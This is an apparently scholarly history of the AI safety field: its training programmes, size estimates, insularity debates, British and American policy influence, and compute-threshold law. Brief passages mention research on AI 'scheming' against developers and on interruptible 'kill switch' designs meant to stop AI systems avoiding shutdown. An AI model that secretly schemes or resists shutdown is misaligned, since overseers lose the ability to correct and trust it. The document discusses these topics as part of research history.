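The 2018 page introduced the subject through dangers that could follow from existing technology even if progress stopped, such as mass unemployment, universal surveillance and the exposure of nuclear submarines. In 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation turned its focus explicitly to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The wiki also says that 80,000 Hours claims, by its own count, to have brought about more than 3,000 significant changes of career plan. That count can't show what those people would have done otherwise.

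### Courses and fellowships

FHI dealt with its hiring problem by training people itself. The Research Scholars Programme, which Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute without having to fit into an existing project. That year FHI also began to fund Oxford doctoral students doing related work in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Several junior researchers later took temporary government posts advising on technology policy. Sandberg, a colleague, says the juniors have gone on to "great things". The university's hiring freeze in 2020 stopped the flow of new researchers into FHI.

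Later programmes take less time. GovAI offers fellowships of about three months, in which early-career researchers complete a supervised project. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taught AI governance online through set readings and small discussion groups. People can take such a course without leaving a job or moving to Oxford, so it can reach many more people than a two-year post and give a large number of beginners the same syllabus.

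The clearest figures on selection are for MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which matches early-career researchers with mentors, mainly for technical work. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Longterm Wiki says that MATS takes more than 100 people a year and that 78 per cent of its alumni work on alignment. It also says that the AI company Anthropic, which pays its own fellows $2,100 a week, hires more than 40 per cent of them full-time.

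These percentages don't measure the value of the training. MATS turns away the great majority of its applicants, so it can choose people who were already able and determined to work in the field, many of whom would have found a way in without it. A fair comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of them also work on alignment a few years later, MATS has mainly selected people rather than trained them.

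The first job might be at a think tank, a company or a government institute, while the Horizon fellowship places people with American policymakers.

### A study of the community from outside

Ahmed and her colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in *First Monday* in April 2024. An epistemic culture is the practices a group uses to decide what it knows. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed people interested in AI safety at AI events, where they formed a tight cluster outside the mainstream. She explains in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that she and her colleagues began the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to give this group a sudden boost.

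They looked first at his FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. They then traced how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety had come together, and examined four kinds of activity in which the resulting community forms its members and its beliefs:

- **Forums and careers advice** bring people in and give them a common vocabulary.
- **Forecasting** turns opinions about when advanced AI will arrive into dates and probabilities that others can cite. The surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues served this purpose in Dafoe's agenda.
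- **Research papers** often appear online without peer review, and because members think the matter urgent, they build on one another's results very quickly.
- **Prize competitions** pay for the best answer to a question that the organisers have chosen, and so attract effort from people who hold no job in the field.

The main finding is that these activities reinforce one another. A student who discovers the field through a careers page reads the forecasts, enters a competition, and may later write papers that new students read. Because people acquire moral convictions and factual claims in the same places, the two are hard to separate.

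The study also argues that the community can survive the loss of a donor, because its members work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations. At the start, Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the research would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. FTX went bankrupt within the year, but the community survived, and Ahmed told Hendrix in 2024 that it was bigger than ever.

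But some of Ahmed's own observations are hard to reconcile with the claim that this is one coherent community. She describes people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her that they liked being around effective altruists and did not accept all the ideas. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Mapping a field by a donor's payments counts such people as members and misses those who never applied for money.

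Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and left out parallel ones, including AI ethics, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. They show how the community's practices could sustain a belief, but they don't measure how many people came to hold it that way.

The study's peer review was also unusual. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell says she was part of "the AI ethics community" and that the contributors did the peer review "with each other". Metcalf says earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping about the people they described, which he thought was unfair. The critics of AI safety, too, had trouble with mainstream reviewers and turned to sympathetic colleagues. The study is safer to use as a careful description of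 practices than as an independent verdict on them, though this doesn't make it wrong.

### How many people work in the field

The most cited estimate of the AI safety field's size comes from a forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

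He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. For organisations with a broader focus, he guessed the fraction of staff who did. His technical list has 70 organisations, three of which had closed by 2025. His non-technical list covers governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy. One copy of the post gives 49 organisations and 500 people for this list, while another gives 45 and 489, which matches the table.

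The table shows how much the profession has changed since Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people at his centre. GovAI now has 40. The European AI Office is the largest employer on the non-technical list, with 50, and the British and American government institutes add another 35. None of these three employers existed seven years earlier.

The apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work since 2022 is probably an overestimate. Organisations that existed by 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in the 2025 table. They would have had to almost triple in three years for the 2022 estimate of 100 to be right, so that estimate probably missed many people. McAleese himself describes growth of about 30 per cent a year, while a fivefold rise in three years would require 71 per cent. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose fast, from 45 in 2022 to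 more than 300 in 2025, but some may have added a fashionable label to work they were already doing.

Readers of the post raised objections that McAleese mostly accepted. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical workers, not 10. He added that the post had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups. The post also overcounted. It listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI.

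The field's boundary is also a matter of judgement. McAleese includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which studies the present social effects of AI and where Ahmed once worked. He also counts 20 people at MATS but leaves out 80,000 Hours and BlueDot, though all three exist largely to bring people into the field. The total is useful as a rough guide to the field's size, which is more than a few hundred people and, on this definition, probably not many thousands.

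### Is the field too closed?

People in a field this small tend to know one another, and *Transformer*'s essay on insularity describes how that can affect research. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told the magazine that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger. Many people in the field live in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, and share offices, houses and friends with the people who fund or review their work.

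Funding comes through the same connections. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to an essay in *Transformer*. *Transformer* discloses in the essay that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Coefficient Giving supplies 80 per cent of the budget of 80,000 Hours, according to Longterm Wiki. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for much of the training, including MATS. Someone could get careers advice, a first grant and news about the field from organisations that share a donor. People who reject the shared premises are also less likely to apply.

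Outsiders have criticized the field's insularity. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed powerful AI was close had written most of the scheming papers, and warned that such researchers may read too much into what they see.

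Insiders make some of the same complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the movement's mistakes, they commonly cited insularity, too little independent thought, too much reliance on theory, and a long neglect of policy. They disagreed about much else. Seven gave some credence to the usual story in which a misaligned system takes over, but two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, and four did not.

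The field is therefore less uniform than a list of its favourite books would suggest. But everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, though several interviewees criticised it. The disagreement was about how a catastrophe might happen, so it doesn't show how people who had not entered the field in the usual way would judge its premises.

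Outside checking would be one remedy, but there seems to be little of it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study. He proposes eight principles for the field, including a requirement for independent verification, and a scale of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

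Navaie's finding supports part of the charge. It does not show that insularity is the cause, because he did not code mainstream AI papers for comparison, and he says that independent verification is limited in mainstream research too. He wants alignment research to meet a stricter standard because a false claim of safety could do irreversible harm. The papers he examined were also technical. A second laboratory could not replicate most governance research, because many of its claims concern what a government or company would do.

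The usual defence is that the field had no alternative. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told *Transformer* that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, another academic, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding the work. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects machines to overtake people within a few years.

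This is a strong defence of the technical researchers, at least for the early years. It is much weaker for governance researchers, who didn't need expensive computers. Oxford, Cambridge and Georgetown all housed institutes that studied the subject, and although relations between Oxford's FHI and its faculty ended badly, the others carried on. The defence also doesn't fit the reasons researchers outside academia gave Krueger for not publishing in the standard venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write one. None of them said that a journal or university had turned them away.

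Universities have also become more welcoming to AI safety. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have plenty of students who want to study it. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who collaborates on AI safety publications and finds that people with mixed credentials link the universities to the companies.

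## How the ideas reached parliaments and governments

People in the field could influence a government mainly by giving evidence to politicians, publishing statements that politicians would notice, or taking jobs as officials and advisers. Parliamentary committees publish transcripts and footnotes, so testimony is the easiest of these to check. The effect of a public statement is visible when a minister quotes it. Officials and advisers do most of their work in private, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists.

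### Expert testimony in Britain

Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers who addressed the UK Parliament, but the list alone is little evidence of what Parliament heard about AI. Two of the eight, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, worked on biological risks. Bostrom gave evidence on digital skills in July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out. The Digital Skills Committee's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015) lists him as director of an Oxford programme on future technology. Two researchers there, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, had estimated that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, a figure Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood. A member of Parliament could therefore have known Bostrom's group well and associated it mainly with unemployment.

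The University of Oxford says Owen Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's call, in October 2016, for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The university dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, but the committee's transcript, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), is dated 24 May.

Cotton-Barratt gave the committee much of FHI's case. He reported that the average expert saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He said it would be too early to study how to control most technologies before anyone had built them, but AI might change society so much that the work was worth starting. He advised members not to legislate for human-level AI yet, but to check that the rules they wrote for current systems would still make sense if those systems became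 far more powerful.

The government was already planning a council on the ethics of data science, and the MP Matt Warman asked whether AI needed a council too. Cotton-Barratt, who had not asked for a commission, replied that the data science council might be about right for now and that the question could come up again in a few years.

FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Life Institute and a smaller group called the Global Priorities Project had jointly suggested a "Warnock-style" commission in written evidence. The name refers to Mary Warnock, who led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The Science and Technology Committee cites this evidence a few paragraphs before its own recommendation. FHI therefore did contribute to the result, although Oxford credits the wrong document for it.

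The campaign group Future Advocacy also asked for a Warnock-style body, and the innovation foundation Nesta proposed a similar "Machine Intelligence Commission". Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who spoke for the Royal Society, had praised the Warnock model to the committee on the same day Cotton-Barratt appeared.

Almost any of these witnesses could have suggested most of the commission's proposed duties, such as drawing up ethical principles. One duty was closer to FHI's concerns, which was to advise on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression", meaning the progress of AI itself. The committee also mentioned a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent it. Stuart Armstrong at FHI and a colleague at DeepMind did this research in response to Bostrom's argument about why machines would avoid shutdown.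 The committee's source for it was a BBC News story. In the same chapter, the committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on transparency, medical data and British leadership in the subject, but left out his forecasts.

Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, played down the distant future when she introduced the report, saying that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, and never created the commission. By 2018 it had instead chosen a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an AI Council and a Government Office for AI.

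### The Lords and the word "superintelligence"

Oxford's other main claim is about the House of Lords committee that heard from Bostrom on 10 October 2017 and later made recommendations on PhD places and the misuse of research.

Dame Wendy Hall, who gave evidence alongside Bostrom, is a more likely source of the recommendation on PhD places than he is. UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) lists her and Michael Wooldridge, both computer scientists, as the other two witnesses. Hall was about to publish a review of AI for the government, in which she and Jérôme Pesenti called for at least 200 more PhD places in the subject. The peers discussed that review in their own report.

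FHI is more likely to have influenced the recommendation on misuse, though probably not through Bostrom's testimony. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, while the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was finishing *AI in the UK* (2018). The first report asked researchers to consider how others might misuse their results, and the committee asked funders to insist on this. *AI in the UK* also cites the earlier report in a note on how AI could automate fraudulent emails, listing FHI first among the institutions behind it. The influence is plausible, but the report on malicious use was not about superintelligence.

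The peers disagreed with Bostrom on that subject. They wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". They also thought that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage. This second conclusion may have come partly from the October session, because FinanceFeeds' *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law* reported that the academics had advised against a general law on AI. That advice is the closest match between the session and the final report, and Oxford does not mention it.

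Wooldridge explains on the website of the University of Oxford's computer science department that select committees first invite written evidence, which anyone may submit, and then use it to plan their hearings. CSER, an existential risk institute, did not use this stage to press the case about existential risk. Its *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) began with the benefits of AI and urged the peers to consider how society would distribute them.

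Oxford also cites the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of parliamentarians with no official powers. In October 2017 the group quoted Dafoe as saying that AI is both a national and an international issue, and recommended that policymakers apply "both a national and international lens". The wording clearly comes from Dafoe, but probably no witness would have objected to the recommendation.

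Parliament also heard from people who disagreed with Bostrom. Lord Rees, one of CSER's founders, chaired a joint meeting of two all-party groups on how to make AI safe. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the speakers were Bostrom, Shahar Avin of CSER, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former White House technology official. The page dates the meeting to July 2017, but Bryson described what was apparently the same meeting in a blog post of July 2018, so one of the dates is probably wrong. Bryson (2018) complained that Bostrom spoke after her and listed two points in his talk that she would have corrected. She argued that many sudden steps forward can add up to a gradual slope, and that this is the best way to think about AI. Her argument was close to Hanson's objection. She was not a complete outsider, though, since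 she was one of the 26 people who wrote the report on malicious use.

FHI's staff also spoke abroad. Bostrom addressed a meeting at the United Nations in October 2015. In 2018, according to GovAI, Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and Bostrom attended a technology summit that President Macron convened. These invitations show that officials were willing to listen, but not that anyone acted differently afterwards.

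Boris Johnson, then prime minister, cited Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in his speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021. Johnson borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent, but he used it to argue for action on climate change.

### The statements of 2023

Public warnings had shaped parliamentary discussion before any researcher spoke. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the Commons committee, opened its hearings in May 2016 by quoting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Later that day she asked a witness about an article by Stephen Hawking and other scientists. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom's argument may have reached the committee through him in much simpler form.

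In 2023 campaigners organised such warnings on a larger scale. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

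The letter's first footnote cites some of the earlier writing, including *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. It also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who objected that the letter ignored the present harms they had written about. No leading laboratory paused, but the letter made the subject front-page news.

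On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The wording resembles the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, but the phrase is too common to prove that anyone borrowed it. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign and easy for politicians to quote.

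Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases people might lose control of a kind of AI sometimes called "superintelligence", but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now. These speeches are the clearest evidence that a text from this movement reached the head of a government.

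Politicians could also quote a warning about AI without understanding the argument behind it. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this sentence to him and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs.

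### Who advised Sunak

Sunak had heard the warning from company heads before the one-sentence statement appeared. On 24 May he met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced the summit.

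He entrusted the preparations to Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat. He had also created a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models, chaired by Ian Hogarth, another investor. Hogarth had published an essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in the *Financial Times* that April. The taskforce's advisory board included Bengio and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The Center for AI Safety was one of the taskforce's first partners. The official responses to strategic writing about AI therefore came partly from people who already worked on the subject or had publicly raised the same concerns.

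*How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, a September 2023 Politico article by Laurie Clarke, drew attention to the influence that people with ties to effective altruism had gained over the government's approach. Clarke quoted critics who feared that present harms would get less attention. The appointments are public, but it is unclear how much they explain, because Sunak also wanted a role for Britain after it left the European Union. An institute that tested AI models offered one without requiring a new law.

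Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a joint declaration, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They used the technical vocabulary of AI safety, referring to problems of control and "alignment with human intent". But they also included bias, privacy and fairness, and did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

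Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers. The early writers had lacked a public organisation like this, with its own technical staff and access to companies' systems. Developers gave that access voluntarily, so the institute could report a danger but not forbid a release. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, gave crime and national security more prominence in its official purpose, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

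### Was it ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year governments that had shown little interest in advanced AI were holding summits about it. The technology may therefore have drawn government attention that two decades of argument had not.

Some official interest in advanced AI predated ChatGPT. The British government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The Commons began its inquiry into AI governance on 20 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, according to the record of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). In January 2023 the committee heard from Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, both of whom Sandberg counts among FHI's staff. Cohen warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone.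 The committee's interim report that August listed an "existential" challenge last of twelve.

But mentioning the issue in a strategy did not make it a priority. The committees of 2016 and 2018 had heard FHI's argument and set most of it aside. By 2023 the argument had changed little, but AI systems had changed a great deal. Anyone could now talk to a machine that wrote essays and computer code, and Bostrom's scenarios took less imagination to picture. This is strong evidence that progress in AI was necessary for the change in official attention.

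Advances in the technology were probably not enough on their own to make the British government act on AI safety. On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and two weeks after GPT-4's, the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new law or regulator and mentioned existential risk only in passing. Ten weeks later Sunak announced a summit on safety. The technology had hardly changed in that time, but the pause letter had drawn publicity, Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers, the meeting in Downing Street had taken place and the statement on extinction had appeared.

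Governments also reacted differently to the same products. Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 and required services to uphold "core socialist values", so their main concern was the content the systems might produce. European lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models to a law they had been drafting since 2021. Britain, with Hogarth and his advisers inside the government, created an institute to test models for catastrophic dangers. ChatGPT prompted all these governments to act, but other influences shaped which dangers they focused on. In Britain, strategic writing was one of those influences, because people who had absorbed it were available to advise.

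### Staff in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, runs the best-known programme for placing people with knowledge of AI in government. It trains its fellows and pays for them to spend a year or two in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical specialists, so a free adviser is attractive. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has similarly sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s.

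Horizon was linked to the Oxford group through its leadership and funding. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had written a syllabus on AI and international security for GovAI in 2018. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder.

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, found Horizon fellows in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and in congressional offices working on AI legislation. He noted that Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that might benefit if new rules made it harder for smaller firms to compete. Critics of the programme in the article also feared that the fellows would steer Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes.

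Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected this account. Horizon said it did not promote a policy agenda or choose fellows for their views on existential risk, and that the host offices decided what the fellows worked on. Open Philanthropy said it did not direct the fellows. Neither reply addresses self-selection. A programme that recruits from a field where many people worry about catastrophe will place many people who share that worry, even if it never asks about their views.

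Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but he did not show that any fellow had changed a particular bill. Showing that would require testimony from colleagues or drafts from before and after the fellow's involvement, which congressional offices rarely release. In December 2023 he also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows in Congress through the AAAS, so if funding fellows gives the funder influence, these companies gained it too.

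The evidence is stronger for the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the American government. Jason Matheny, a former member of FHI and the first head of CSET, became RAND's chief executive in 2022 after working in the Biden White House. In *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*, also from December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. The order included some of their recommendations, including a duty to report the training of models that used more than a set amount of computation. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, partly for work on AI.

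RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed. It defended this as part of its normal work of giving policymakers research and analysis, and denied that its donors determined its advice. Politico had also obtained a recording of a staff meeting at which Matheny said that officials were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for help. However, Matheny had worked among those officials until the previous year, so it is hard to say which side had persuaded the other.

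Biden's order also covered civil rights, workers, immigration and the government's own use of AI. Other groups had advised on these subjects for years, so RAND's part in the order does not make all of it a product of effective altruism. The order also had origins outside scholarship. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

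Later appointments are public and less disputed. In 2024 the American government's new AI safety institute made Christiano its head of AI safety. The clearest case in Britain is Jade Leung, who was a project manager at GovAI in 2018, worked on governance at OpenAI, and then became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung could put the field's ideas into practice without first persuading a committee. But her advice in government may have differed from what she would have given at Oxford, since an adviser also has to serve a minister's aims.

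### The word in official use

British ministers have been slow to move from setting up AI institutes to passing laws. In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) lists no such bill.

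In the United States, the language of AI policy has changed faster than the law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

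*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report to which FHI researchers contributed, recommended stronger third-party audits, and OpenAI said it would adopt several of the report's proposals. But large companies commonly have auditors and board committees, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The accord contains little of Bostrom's case for collaboration between developers. Its signatories promised to supervise themselves while continuing to compete. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

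After Trump met President Xi in September, the American government announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Regular talks could build some of the trust that Dafoe listed in 2018 among the conditions for an agreement, and the incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither lets one country inspect the other's laboratories.

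According to the American account, Washington and Beijing both agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026). Chinese officials could accept talks about risk without accepting Bostrom's picture of superintelligence.

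The American usage does not show that Trump's officials had accepted it either. By 2026 AI companies had been using "superintelligence" for years to describe what they hoped to build, and the White House may have taken the word from them. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). The next exchange between Washington and Beijing is due by November.

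## How a research proposal became law

Compute thresholds tie legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. They are a good test of whether this research influenced law, because readers can compare the numbers and definitions in the papers with those in the statutes. The United States adopted the first threshold in October 2023, and the European Union, California and New York followed.

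### Why researchers chose computation

Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models because they are harder to copy. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, argued that writers on AI and society had paid too little attention to chips. He described an international supply chain that governments already treated as a national security concern, and ended by considering hardware as a policy tool. He was concerned with surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states, so the idea did not come only from people worried about superintelligence. Dafoe included computing power in his research agenda later the same year.

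*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* credits Hwang as among the first to see the importance of hardware, and gives four reasons why it suits regulation:

- Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, while a published algorithm is available to everybody.
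- Regulators can count computation and check a developer's figures.
- A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips, and the machines that print their circuits.

The paper, whose 19 authors included staff of OpenAI and GovAI, also warned that controls on computing could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. It appeared in February 2024, after the first threshold had become law, so it explains the reasoning but cannot have caused that law.

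### What the number counts

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The total is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

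Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so it can work out in advance whether the law will apply.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI calculate that one A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. About 10,000 of them would need a year to reach 10²⁶. They estimate that renting newer chips for such a run would cost $70 million, or $7 million for 10²⁵, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They acknowledge that there is no standard method of counting operations, but the computation used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so small differences in method matter little. At that rate, the largest training runs would go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about twenty months.

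### *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, was the paper closest to the later laws. It proposed rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Its 24 authors worked at companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and at universities and research institutes. They included Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had all worked on FHI's earlier projects or with its staff.

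"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that models spread quickly once someone copies or steals them. Regulators would therefore need to act before release and sometimes before training. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a means of enforcement, which might include licences. It also argued that developers should not release a model if tests showed severe risks that they could not reduce.

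These rules needed a definition that developers could apply before they knew what a model could do. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a computation threshold, "for example, 10²⁶", but said they had no definite recommendation. They suggested exempting every model below the threshold to reassure small companies and universities. They estimated a training run of this size would cost nearly $100 million or more in computation alone.

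In the appendix, Anderljung and colleagues anticipated two of the main objections to the idea. Better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less computation, and someone could take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further. For the first problem, they suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

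### The American order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to include training plans, protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). The tests covered dangers including biological weapons, hacking and "self-replication".

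The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough in theory to reach 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. All these figures were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them.

The number matches the example in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but the match is weak evidence of borrowing because the number is a power of ten. It was also a natural choice for a government that wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

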